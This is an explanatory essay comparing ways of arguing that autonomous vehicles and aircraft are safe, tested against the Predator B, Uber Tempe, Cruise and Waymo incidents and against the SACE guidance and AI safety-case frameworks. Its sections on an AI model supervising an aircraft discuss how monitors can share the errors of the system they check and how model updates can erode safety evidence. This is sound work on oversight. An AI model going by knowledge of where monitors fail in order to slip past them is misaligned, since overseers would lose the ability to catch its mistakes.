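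Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose two measures to extend controllability to driverless vehicles. "Transferability" is the system's ability to hand over to a backup and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do, which addresses the role of people as peers. They also distinguish the backup that engineers designed from the one achievable in a particular place, since a vehicle can't pull over onto a hard shoulder that is blocked. These measures would still need acceptance thresholds, but a manufacturer using them would have to show that something can prevent the harm, instead of assuming that a driver will.

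### If the supervisor is a machine

In 2009, Alexander and colleagues gave a further reason for keeping a human in the system. They wrote that after 40 years of research, artificial intelligence was nowhere near a general solution, and even the most advanced planning and learning algorithms required extensive configuration for each task, so work that needed human thinking still needed a human.

That description was fair at the time but is now out of date. General-purpose AI models can attempt an unfamiliar task from written instructions, without anyone configuring them for it. A team can no longer assume that only a human could interpret a procedure or improvise, so it has to compare the candidates for the job. A model could watch every aircraft at once without getting bored, and the evidence on vigilance would not count against it.

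The team would still need evidence that a supervising model prevents the hazard, and the model's mistakes might coincide with the aircraft's. Suppose the aircraft chooses a dangerous landing place once in 100 engine failures, and the model misses one dangerous choice in ten. If these errors are independent, one engine failure in 1,000 leads to a dangerous landing. But if half of the aircraft's bad choices come from misleading camera images that always cause the model to miss them too, about one in 180 does. The team should therefore test the model on the cases that the aircraft got wrong, and do the same with a human supervisor who sees only the aircraft's camera images.

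## Which hazards each approach finds or misses

Nobody can test a supervising model for errors that coincide with the aircraft's until somebody thinks of the possibility. Accident investigations give a rough idea of how well each approach prompts engineers to think of hazards in advance. For each of four cases, one can ask three questions:

- Would a comparison with humans have exposed the hazard?
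- Would the system's level of autonomy have required the capability it lacked?
- Would a precept from the Department of Defense's 2007 or 2021 guide have covered the hazard, if the engineers had written out the reason for it?

### A frozen console in Arizona

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on a night patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but nobody was hurt.

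The ground station had two nearly identical consoles with the same lever, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the console used to fly the aircraft, the lever supplied fuel to the engine when it was forward and cut the fuel off when it was in the middle. On the other console, the lever controlled the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

According to the *Brief of Accident* (2007) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot's console froze and he transferred control to the other console without first matching their levers, a step the checklist required. This stopped the engine. A warning appeared four seconds later, but the alarm had the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and didn't know why.

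He decided to shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route. But the aircraft couldn't climb without engine power. To save its battery, it had also switched off the satellite link, which its automatic ignition needed, and the transponder that showed controllers where it was.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who was supposed to be in the room. It also blamed unresolved console freezes, the manufacturer's maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports nine freezes in three months, two of them before take-off on the day of the accident. The technician had responded by swapping the processor cards between the consoles, which may only move a fault to the backup.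 In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft while switching consoles, but restarted it.

Comparing the drone with a crewed aircraft would have exposed only part of the problem. A pilot on board can hear and feel an engine stop, so it would have been hard to claim that the remote pilot would notice as quickly. But a list of tasks from crewed flying wouldn't have included moving to a different console in mid-flight.

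Considering the level of autonomy wouldn't have revealed the problem with the lever either, because the lever was dangerous while a human was flying the aircraft by remote control. It might have helped with the lost link. A team that listed each function with and without the link, as in the cargo aircraft's table, would have had reason to ask who restarts the engine when the link is lost. The NTSB recommended a way to restart the engine that doesn't depend on the line-of-sight link.

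The aircraft arguably conformed to DSP-14 of the 2007 guide, since it entered a predetermined state. Writing out the reason for climbing would have been more useful, because climbing makes it easier to recover the link only if the engine is running. DSP-7, on safe changes of mode, arguably covers the change of console, but someone applying it would not easily think of a camera lever.

The cargo aircraft's lost-link argument has the same gap. If an engine failure also stopped the radio, the aircraft would try to follow its stored route without an engine. None of the argument's seven supporting claims covers this case.

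### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system didn't predict she would cross because she wasn't in a crosswalk.

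The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so it relied on the human operator to take over. She had been watching a television show on her phone, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows the effect that design choice may have had. If the car was travelling at 39 mph when it recognised the danger, took half a second to apply the brakes and then slowed by seven metres per second every second, it would have hit her at about 26 mph.

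The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

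A comparison with human drivers would have exposed both technical faults, but only if it assessed the software alone. Competent drivers know that people cross roads in the wrong place, and they brake even when it is too late to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so a team that assumed the operator would be attentive would have found the car and operator together acceptable.

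Whether the team would notice the Volvo's missing emergency braking depends on which level they assigned, since J3016 bases levels on the makers' intentions. If they had classed the Volvo as a prototype driverless car, it would have had to reach a safe condition by itself, and the missing braking would have been obvious. Uber used it with a human watching the road, and a car classed that way doesn't have to reach a safe condition without human help.

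The guides would have helped mainly through their rule on aborting operations, which depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. A team that wrote down this dependence might have compared the 1.2 seconds available with the 2.72 seconds drivers took on average in takeover experiments. The 2007 precepts don't mention avoiding traffic, so they wouldn't have led anyone to ask how the car predicted a pedestrian's path.

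### A safety manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when she stopped in front of a Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi started moving again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

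Cruise (2024) published a report that it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Just before impact, only the woman's raised leg was visible to the car's laser sensors, so the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from detecting this.

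The car stopped when it detected one wheel turning differently from the others. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. A scenario that covered the seconds after a collision would have exposed the hazard. But the scenario version of the human-equivalence argument, as written for the cargo aircraft, covers only whether the aircraft avoids each collision, so its tests could end at the moment of impact. The hazard hadn't shown up in accident rates either, because this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles.

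Assessors can also shift the human baseline to suit the result, as Koopman complains Exponent did. Exponent accepted that the car could safely accelerate towards the woman while she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down in that situation. When the car then failed to react quickly, Exponent compared it with a human who couldn't have reacted in time either.

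The level-of-autonomy approach did worst in this case. Level 4 requires a car to reach a safe condition by itself, which J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". Cruise's car had that capability, but injured the woman further by using it to pull over. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which isn't necessarily the least risky thing to do.

DSP-11 of the 2021 guide covers entering a safe state after a failure. Read literally, it might not have applied, since Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. But if Cruise's engineers had written out why pulling over is safe, their reason would have been that other vehicles are less likely to hit a car that has left the flow of traffic. This assumes that nobody is underneath the car, and a team that listed its assumptions would have had a fair chance of noticing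 this.

Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded taxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly out of the way. If so, engineers trying to keep roads clear made the cars more dangerous after a collision. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks the road.

Much of what went wrong afterwards was organisational, and none of the three questions covers a company's behaviour after an accident. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise didn't point it out when it briefed regulators. California suspended its permit three weeks later.

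### Stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The school district in Austin had reported 19 such incidents that autumn, several of them after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo said nobody was injured.

Crash rates don't reveal the hazard of passing stopped school buses, because passing one when no child is crossing doesn't count as a crash. Comparing Waymo's cars with average drivers might not have helped either, since some human drivers also pass stopped buses. A careful and competent driver would stop, so comparing the cars' behaviour with that driver's would have exposed the hazard if the tests had included a stopped school bus.

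J3016's levels don't specify which traffic rules a car must follow. The Department of Defense wrote its precepts for military systems, and a team would struggle to identify hazards involving school buses from any of them. Watching traffic outside a school in Austin for a morning would have been more useful for finding those hazards.

### The results side by side

| Case | Comparison with humans | Level of autonomy | Precept with its reason |
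|---|---|---|---|
| Predator B, 2006 | Partly: exposes the poor engine warning, misses the lever | Partly: raises the question of restarting the engine without a link | Partly: exposes the assumption that the engine is running |
| Uber, 2018 | Yes, if the software is judged without its operator | Only if the team assigns the level of a driverless car | Partly: exposes the reliance on an attentive operator |
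| Cruise, 2023 | Only if the scenarios continue after the collision | No: the required capability caused the dragging | Probably, if the team lists its assumptions |
| Waymo, 2025 | Only if the tests include a stopped school bus | No | No |

Comparison with humans has the best record of finding hazards, but nearly every success depends on somebody having thought of the right scenario. This makes it a poor way to discover hazards, though it works well for judging those the team has already identified. It is especially likely to miss failures that no human would make. For example, drivers don't normally set off with a person trapped under the car, so a team that starts from human driving is unlikely to write a test for it.

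In three of the cases, the danger arose when control passed, or should have passed, from one operator or system to another. The Predator's engine stopped as control was transferred between two consoles. Uber's software left the emergency to an operator who wasn't watching, and Cruise's car moved off before its remote staff could see what had happened. Each side of these transfers might have looked acceptable when analysed separately. A safety case therefore needs claims about the transfer itself, such as what state each side must be in and who is responsible for the system during the transfer.

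Safety responses were also hazards. The Predator's pilot turned off a working link to trigger the lost-link procedure, although the NTSB thought he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. Cruise's car pulled over to reduce risk. A team that treats "enters a safe state" as the end of its argument will miss such cases. For the cargo aircraft, a similar mistake would be to taxi clear of the runway after a hard landing without checking whether anyone is in the way.

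### What an analysis of the system itself would find

Analysts would have found most of these hazards by asking when it would be dangerous for the system to do exactly what its designers intended. System Theoretic Process Analysis, which McCloskey and colleagues recommend, includes a version of this question for every command. For example, it is dangerous to transfer control if the levers don't match, to pull over if somebody is under the car, or to withhold the brakes if somebody is in front of it.

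Engineers can answer this question only if they know the system in detail. They could not have learned from a human baseline, an autonomy scale or a general guide that the Predator's fuel lever was also a camera control. Once they know this, the remedy is fairly obvious. After the crash, designers proposed preventing the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions.

Customs and Border Protection told the NTSB that it hadn't used a system safety process or required the manufacturer to assess the aircraft comprehensively. A good analysis would also have used the service record, which already contained the repeated freezes and the Coast Guard's engine shutdown.

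Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, tested a "bow-tie" analysis against the NTSB's findings on the accident and found that it would have missed several roles and causes. A bow-tie diagram puts the hazard in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers against each in between. Analyses of this kind typically concentrate on technical failures and don't identify whose decisions contributed to them. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli propose a safety case that states who has each duty and shows how performing it reduces risk. For Uber, that might have meant asking who was responsible for checking on operators and what would replace the second operator.

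### Judging with hindsight

Matching a precept to an accident is easy once an investigator has explained the cause. Before the accident, the engineers would have had to pick out the fuel lever from hundreds of other controls that never caused trouble. Each "partly" in the table may therefore be too high a rating.

The guides have a further advantage in that the Department of Defense's specialists may have had such accidents in mind. The department published the first guide fourteen months after the Predator crash and the second more than three years after the Tempe crash.

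The four cases also aren't a representative sample. They attracted attention because something went visibly wrong, so they provide no evidence about the hazards each approach would have helped engineers prevent. Three involve cars, which a defence guide isn't meant to cover. The evidence on Cruise comes from a report the company paid for, and Koopman advises readers to assume it presents the most favourable picture possible.

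### Whether safety cases work at all

There is little evidence that any way of structuring a safety case makes systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, and they consider reports of successful large projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Alexander also co-wrote the 2008 comparison of the three approaches. The main review of this evidence, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews in which people described their own practice.

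They don't conclude that safety cases are useless. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence, because accidents are rare and companies seldom share data. But producing a safety case costs money that could go towards other safety work, so they want to know whether and when it is better than the alternatives.

Some critics think safety cases can do harm. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that they encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought they should try to show that it is *unsafe*, which is the aim of hazard analysis.

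Habli and colleagues accept that this criticism is credible. They reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. By 2000, researchers at York and the consultancy Adelard were recommending that engineers develop the safety case alongside the design. Doing so reduces the bias somewhat, because engineers have less to defend when the design can still change.

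Defenders can also reply that the alternatives have the same problem, since a team that fills in a hazard log to show that every risk is low is also looking for a particular answer. An explicit argument at least gives a sceptic something to attack, but this only helps if the sceptic has enough independence and time to attack it. Researchers have developed notations that record objections alongside the claims they challenge, but a team can use these to list weak objections and answer them.

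The bias can affect all three approaches. A team can choose a human baseline that makes the system look good, assign a convenient level of autonomy, or invent a reason for having followed a precept. Explicit rationale seems slightly less vulnerable, because other people can check the assumptions behind a written reason, but nobody has tested this.

### How to compare the three fairly

Habli and colleagues sketch a study that compares a GSN safety case with a hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. They suggest studying conventional braking software in a piloted airliner and software that autonomously taxis an uncrewed aircraft. A clearer argument might make little difference for the braking software but reduce accidents with the taxiing software, where the problem is less familiar. Researchers would use interviews and observation to see whether engineers understood the hazards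 better, and then count safety events over five years.

They admit that this would be expensive and that no company is likely to develop the same safety case several times for an experiment. They consider case studies of real projects more practical. They also want researchers to explain how a method is supposed to improve safety, so that a study can test the intermediate steps. Five years would be too short to compare collisions in a fleet as small as the cargo operator's.

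A cheaper experiment could test only whether each approach helps engineers find hazards. Researchers would choose several real designs whose faults were discovered later and are not widely known. They would randomly assign teams of engineers to four groups and give every team the original design documents and the same amount of time. One group would use a human-equivalence argument, one an autonomy-level argument and one an explicit-rationale argument, while a control group would do only a hazard analysis. Assessors who didn't know which group each team was in would score the team's list of hazards against the known faults and record how many of its other concerns were worth investigating.

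Half the teams in each group would have to argue that the system was safe and the other half that it was unsafe. This would test Leveson's criticism directly, without needing more teams.

Suppose the control teams find half of the faults on average, and scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Nine teams per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting an approach that raised the average by 20 points. If each team had three engineers working for a week, the experiment would take 108 engineer-weeks. Detecting a 10-point improvement would require about four times as many teams.

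## How current safety case frameworks use the three approaches

Until someone runs such an experiment, a team has to choose the structure of its safety case by judgement, and a published framework is the obvious place to start.

In 2008, Defence Standard 00-56 required a safety case before anyone could certify an autonomous system, but no guidance existed on how to structure one, according to the abstract of a comparison by Alexander and colleagues. They reviewed several plausible approaches, including human equivalence, levels of autonomy and explicit rationale, and used the review to produce "an initial recommended approach". They also concluded that much of the published advice on autonomous system safety was "either of very low value or potentially dangerous".

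The abstract doesn't describe the recommended approach or identify the bad advice, but examples of bad advice are easy to find. The 2007 precept that a design should minimise risk in every phase of its life adds almost nothing to a safety case, and the precept on lost links would allow an aircraft to circle low over a runway. By 2009, Alexander and colleagues had also defined "a basic approach" to deriving safety requirements, which they mention in their paper on human roles.

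Later frameworks tend to organise the argument around hazards and operating conditions rather than any one of the three approaches. Human baselines, levels of autonomy and written reasons each have a narrower role.

### SACE's main argument

The most detailed example also comes from York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages and 31 activities, with GSN patterns for the argument at each stage. Alexander, its second author, also led the 2008 comparison. York first issued SACE in July 2022. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, mainly revises the last stage, on verification.

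For the cargo aircraft, the upper part of the argument would look like this:

- Claim: the aircraft is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Context: a definition of "sufficiently safe".
  - Claim: it is sufficiently safe within its intended operating context.
    - Claim: the team has sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario.
      - Claim: the aircraft satisfies its "safe operating concept", the requirements and limits that mitigate those scenarios.
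  - Claim: it remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

SACE also requires an argument for the most important items of context. The simple GSN example in the first section lacked one for its list of hazards. Hawkins and colleagues attach a separate argument to the list of hazardous scenarios, and this argument must show that the list is complete and correct. This argument can't guarantee completeness, but it gives reviewers specific reasoning to challenge.

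SACE supplements a company's existing safety process and covers only what autonomy changes. The existing process still handles hazards such as fires and broken hinges. It would probably also handle the Predator's fuel lever, which was dangerous even with a human flying the aircraft. A team therefore shouldn't expect SACE to make up for a weak existing process.

### The human baseline becomes an input

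In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues leave the team to define "sufficiently safe" after considering the law, ethics and the risks that stakeholders will tolerate. A British military team could use ALARP and a limit on tolerable risk, and a car manufacturer could use the standard of a careful and competent driver.

They discuss comparison with humans only as an example of how hard it is to define sufficient safety. They cite the Law Commissions' consultation on three possible standards for self-driving cars, none of which won a majority, and add that drivers vary enormously in age, health, experience and distraction. They also warn that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent conventional one, so a direct comparison may not settle what is sufficient. They mention another option, judging the vehicle in specific scenarios instead of on average,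 which should help to distribute risk fairly.

Under SACE, human equivalence can set the threshold but doesn't determine the argument's structure. If the cargo team changed its limit from one collision per 100,000 flight hours to one per million, the diagram would keep the same boxes, but a collision-free record used as evidence would have to cover three million hours instead of 300,000.

This separation is sensible, because the engineers who can find hazards aren't necessarily the right people to decide how much risk the public should bear. But it allows a team to complete all eight stages with a threshold that nobody has properly defended. SACE's top-level pattern includes a place for an argument that the definition is acceptable. SACE offers patterns for nearly everything else that autonomy affects, but not for that argument.

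### From operating context to hazardous scenarios

Levels of autonomy come up in the first stage, where the team describes what the system does by itself. Hawkins and colleagues use the road vehicle levels as an example, in which a Level 3 car might drive itself only in traffic jams while a Level 4 car drives itself fully under defined conditions. The team must state the limits of each autonomous capability and who is responsible for what, including anyone who monitors the system, but it doesn't have to assign a level. The cargo aircraft's table of functions, with and without its link, would provide most of this information.

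The team then describes the operating domain. Too little detail can leave out features that affect safety. For example, the description for an office robot might include walls and doors but not their material, even though laser sensors can miss translucent ones. The description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should distinguish children from adults. If the cargo team listed "other aircraft" without separating gliders from powered aircraft, it could overlook that its detector might be much worse at spotting gliders. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations soon becomes impossible to analyse.

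In the second stage, the team takes each decision the system makes and compares the real state of the world with what the system believes. Here is the method applied to a possible collision near the airfield:

| Is a light aircraft on a collision course? | Does the cargo aircraft believe so? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Turn away | Safe, if the turn is early enough and the way is clear |
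| Yes | Yes | Keep course | Possible collision |
| Yes | No | Keep course | Possible collision |
| No | Yes | Turn away | Needless swerve, possibly towards other traffic |
| No | No | Keep course | Safe |

Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by the situation and the decision, and treat the belief as a possible cause. The second and third rows are therefore the same hazardous scenario, in which a light aircraft is on a collision course with the cargo aircraft and the cargo aircraft doesn't change course, but they need different remedies. If the cargo aircraft detected the light aircraft, the team has to improve how it makes decisions. If it didn't, the team has to improve its detection.

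In the table, the team also considers when an intended action would be dangerous, which would have exposed several of the faults in the accidents above. The results still depend on where the team ends the scenario. SACE ends a scenario when the system has successfully completed it, so a team could easily analyse how to avoid a collision and never consider the seconds after one, when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian.

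### Requirements, design and failures

The third stage produces the safe operating concept. Its requirements cover the behaviour of the whole system, such as "the aircraft shall begin to turn at least ten seconds before a collision", rather than individual components such as the radar. The concept can also include "reduced operating domains", which are tighter limits for particular conditions. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues slowly to a safe place.

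A limit that suits one vehicle may barely help another. A shuttle that halves its speed doubles the time it has before it reaches a stationary obstacle. If the cargo aircraft slows from 50 to 40 metres per second while a light aircraft approaches at 50, it gains only 11% more time, so avoiding the airfield would work better.

This way of handling faults is more precise than a change in level of autonomy. A car that enters emergency roadworks might lower its speed, hand everything except lane keeping to the driver, or do both. A single level would describe the handover reasonably well but would not show the lower speed at all.

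In the fourth stage, the team divides these requirements among subsystems and then components. The risk is that a component meets its numerical requirement without fulfilling the intention behind it. Suppose the cargo aircraft takes two seconds to decide on a turn, so it must detect traffic twelve seconds before a collision. If the team assumed a closing speed of 100 metres per second, it would specify a detection range of 1,200 metres, well within the aircraft's 1,500-metre range in haze. But traffic closing at 150 metres per second must be detected at 1,800 metres, so the detector would meet its own requirement while the aircraft failed to meet the twelve-second one. SACE calls for the team to explain why the lower requirements capture the intention of the higher ones, because a link between two lines in a database doesn't show this.

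The next stage is design, where each important decision also needs a justification. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to consider robustness to unexpected situations, tolerance of known faults, and a monitor that checks the system's behaviour during operation. They note that backup components help little if they share the same weaknesses. They also require the monitor to be independent of the components it checks, but allow it to use the same inputs. That exception needs care, because misleading camera images could cause the monitor and the aircraft to make the same mistake, as can happen with a supervising model.

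In the sixth stage, the team looks for new dangers that the design itself creates. They can use HAZOP, in which engineers apply prompts such as "more", "less" and "other than" to each part of a design. For a detector, "more" might mean reporting two objects where there is one, and "other than" might mean putting an object in the wrong class. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". Both "other than" and "intermittent" describe what happened in Tempe, where Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times. The prompts might have led someone to ask what the car would do when this happened, though engineers would still have had to work out how to fix it.

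Most of the overlap between SACE and an explicit-rationale argument is in these middle stages. An explicit-rationale argument starts from a rule and explains which mishap it prevents, whereas SACE starts from a hazardous scenario and explains why the requirements mitigate it. Starting from the hazard makes it harder to include a rule that does nothing for the system. It also loses the hints in an official guide, so a team still has good reason to compare its scenarios with the Department of Defense's precepts.

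### Leaving the intended context

The cargo aircraft will eventually meet weather it wasn't designed for. SACE's seventh stage requires claims that the system recognises when it is leaving its operating domain, follows a strategy to minimise risk while outside it, and remains safe during the transition.

Recognising the boundary can be difficult. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow, and has to determine when sleet has become snow. A car that can't directly measure whether rain is too heavy may use the setting of its automatic wipers instead. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit, to allow for inaccurate readings. The system also has to avoid switching back and forth when conditions hover around the limit. Otherwise, the cargo aircraft could alert its supervisor every few seconds.

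To minimise risk, the system may return to its operating domain, adopt a simple protective mode or hand over to a human. Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about handing over, citing evidence that a driver can need around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, far longer than the 2.72 seconds drivers took on average to start using the controls. They add that a human who misunderstands the system may override a safe action, as the cargo supervisor would if he aborted an avoiding turn.

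They also note that the engineers who decide whether a risk is acceptable are usually not the people who bear it. For a car, the people at risk are its occupants and other road users. SACE therefore asks the team to document which risks each stakeholder is willing to bear and to explain the basis for accepting them. The pilots who use the small airfield would have to be among those stakeholders, but documenting a risk on their behalf does not mean they have agreed to it.

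Separate claims about transitions are an improvement, because many of the accidents happened when control passed from one operator or system to another. SACE's generic model has four states, defined by whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its operating domain. The model covers handovers from software to a supervisor, but it wouldn't cover the Predator's change of console, because a human was in control before and after. A team with several control stations should add the transitions between them.

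### Verification

The eighth stage requires evidence that the system meets its requirements, through testing, formal verification or both. Tests can use the real system, but they can't cover everything, and the team has to justify the coverage it achieves. Simulation covers more but may not represent the world accurately. Formal verification covers every case in a mathematical model, but the results apply to the real system only if the model describes the system and its surroundings fairly. Hawkins and colleagues advise using it cautiously for autonomous systems and combining it with testing.

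They call for tests that cover the safety requirements, the features of the operating domain, the operating scenarios, and rare situations with serious consequences. The number of combinations grows quickly. If the cargo route has ten relevant features, such as wind and visibility, and each has three settings, there are 59,049 combinations. At one flight test a day, the team would need about 160 years to test them all. A simulator that ran one combination per second would finish in under 17 hours.

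SACE doesn't specify how many tests are enough. A team that claims a collision rate still needs statistical evidence for it, which even a well-organized set of passed scenarios doesn't provide.

### Guides and templates

SACE is a guide that lists many things a team "shall" do, so teams can misuse it in the same way as the 2007 precepts. Its patterns contain blanks for the names of hazards, requirements and pieces of evidence, and a team could fill in every blank with a real document without giving a convincing reason for any claim.

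Hawkins and colleagues recommend that readers also know other guidance, including a guide from the Safety Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems. This guide comes closest to explicit rationale. In a draft leaflet for an earlier edition, the club explains that each objective comes with a discussion of how it contributes to safety and examples of ways to meet it. A team therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the writers' reasons, as Holloway and Graydon had to for DO-178C, but it still has to show that those reasons hold for its own aircraft.

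*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides smaller pieces that a team can assemble. It uses Claims–Arguments–Evidence, a notation that serves much the same purpose as GSN. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors that use machine learning. The first three correspond to parts of SACE. AMLAS, a separate York method, covers machine-learning components, and SACE refers to it when a requirement applies to one. The templates are organised around engineering tasks, so a team could use them with or without a human baseline.

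### Safety cases for general AI systems

Lee and colleagues extend safety cases to AI systems whose capabilities are, in large part, discovered by developers only after training. They classified claims, arguments and evidence using 112 studies they collected in August 2025. Two of their argument types correspond closely to parts of the 2008 comparison.

A *comparative* argument is a claim that a system is no worse than some baseline. One of their examples is that a system's misclassification rate is no higher than the human baseline, with 95% confidence. This is the outcome version of human equivalence, except that the baseline can also be an older system or another AI.

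A *normative* argument infers safety from conformity to a standard. Lee and colleagues give the example of arguing that a system follows a safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The second claim is a bold one, and an explicit-rationale argument would have to prove it. Lee and colleagues accept that conformity serves as a proxy for acceptable safety, without demonstrating any new reduction in risk. Their *causal* arguments supply that demonstration by explaining how a measure controls a hazard. An explicit-rationale argument therefore combines normative and causal arguments.

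These frameworks have no type of argument based on levels of autonomy. The nearest is a capability-oriented argument, which shows that the system can't do something harmful because of its design or its own limitations, whereas an autonomy-level argument shows that it can do what its level requires, such as avoiding traffic without approval. For example, a capability-oriented argument might show that a system can't start a task without explicit human instruction. That restriction would put the system low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the safety argument relies on the restriction, not the level.

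The summary table lists 22 studies as explicit examples of normative arguments and nine of comparative ones, which suggests that arguing from conformity is more common than arguing from comparison. Many of the comparative claims reviewed didn't establish how well the baseline system was assured, or didn't set a quantitative threshold. Unless a team establishes how well the baseline was assured, it can't support the premise that people accept the baseline's safety. It also needs a threshold to give the claim that a new system is "no worse" a precise meaning.

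### A comparison of tender reviewers

Lee and colleagues illustrate the comparative argument with a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The team gave the model the scoring criteria but no past decisions, because training on past decisions would have inflated its agreement with the humans.

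Nobody knows the "correct" score for a tender, so the researchers measured how consistently the reviewers scored. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI. They conclude that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one on the relevant measures.

The figures support much less than that. If the percentages count the tenders on which reviewers disagreed, they differ by less than half a tender. If we treat the two sets of reviews as independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.5 percentage points better to 3 points worse.

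Their threshold is also too loose for the claim. They accept a difference of up to 5% between the pairs, but they compare that limit with the AI pair's own inconsistency, which is 2.8%. If the limit applies to the difference, the new process could pass with 8% inconsistency, more than two and a half times the human figure. If it applies to the inconsistency, the process could pass at 5%, which is still two-thirds higher than the human figure.

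A human and an AI can also agree on a bad decision. If the AI shared its colleague's preference for well-known suppliers, the reviews would be more consistent but no fairer. The cargo team would make a similar mistake if it judged the aircraft's choices of landing place by how often the supervisor agreed with them, when both relied on the same camera images.

Procurement policy had already accepted the human process, so the researchers also decided not to argue that it was a suitable baseline. That is reasonable for a legal question about who may review a tender, but the policy's acceptance doesn't show that two human reviewers were fair. In their own review, the researchers had criticised other studies for leaving the baseline's quality unclear.

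### When the system keeps changing

SACE covers work done before a system enters service, although it takes later phases into account. Lee and colleagues put more weight on the period after that, because an organisation may build on an AI model that another company updates without notice. If the cargo operator used such a model as a supervisor, an update could suddenly make the operator's evidence out of date.

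One of their patterns for this situation compares each version with the previous one and looks for a statistically significant decline. Used alone, it could let risk rise gradually. If each update increased the number of dangerous landing places the supervising model missed by 5%, a change too small for the tests to detect, the model would miss nearly twice as many after 14 updates. The team should also compare each new version with the original baseline.

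The two frameworks also differ in how they handle hazards that can't all be listed in advance. Hawkins and colleagues want the list of hazardous scenarios to be as complete as possible, though they accept that a complex environment will always produce some that nobody listed. Lee and colleagues consider a full list infeasible for AI systems, so their safety argument includes a continuing search for new hazards. Hawkins and colleagues' approach is more realistic for the cargo aircraft, which has a narrow operating domain, than for a general-purpose model that people can ask to do anything.

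Despite these differences, both frameworks tie safety claims to stated conditions, require a reason for each step from evidence to claim, and call for revising the argument as the team learns more. Neither treats a human baseline or conformity to a guide as sufficient for every system.

### Evidence from use

Four years after its first issue, SACE still says that fuller case studies are planned. Its many examples, from insulin pumps to excavators, illustrate single steps, and none follows one system from its operating context to a finished safety case. An outsider therefore can't tell how much work the whole process takes or whether it changes a design.

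The Safety Critical Systems Club states in a publicity leaflet that developers were using its guide to support safety cases on various systems, but doesn't name them. The tender pilot is better documented, but it tested one comparison on synthetic bids, where a mistake would waste money or be unfair to bidders but wouldn't cause a collision. This is consistent with Habli and colleagues' view that evidence for the value of safety cases is weak.

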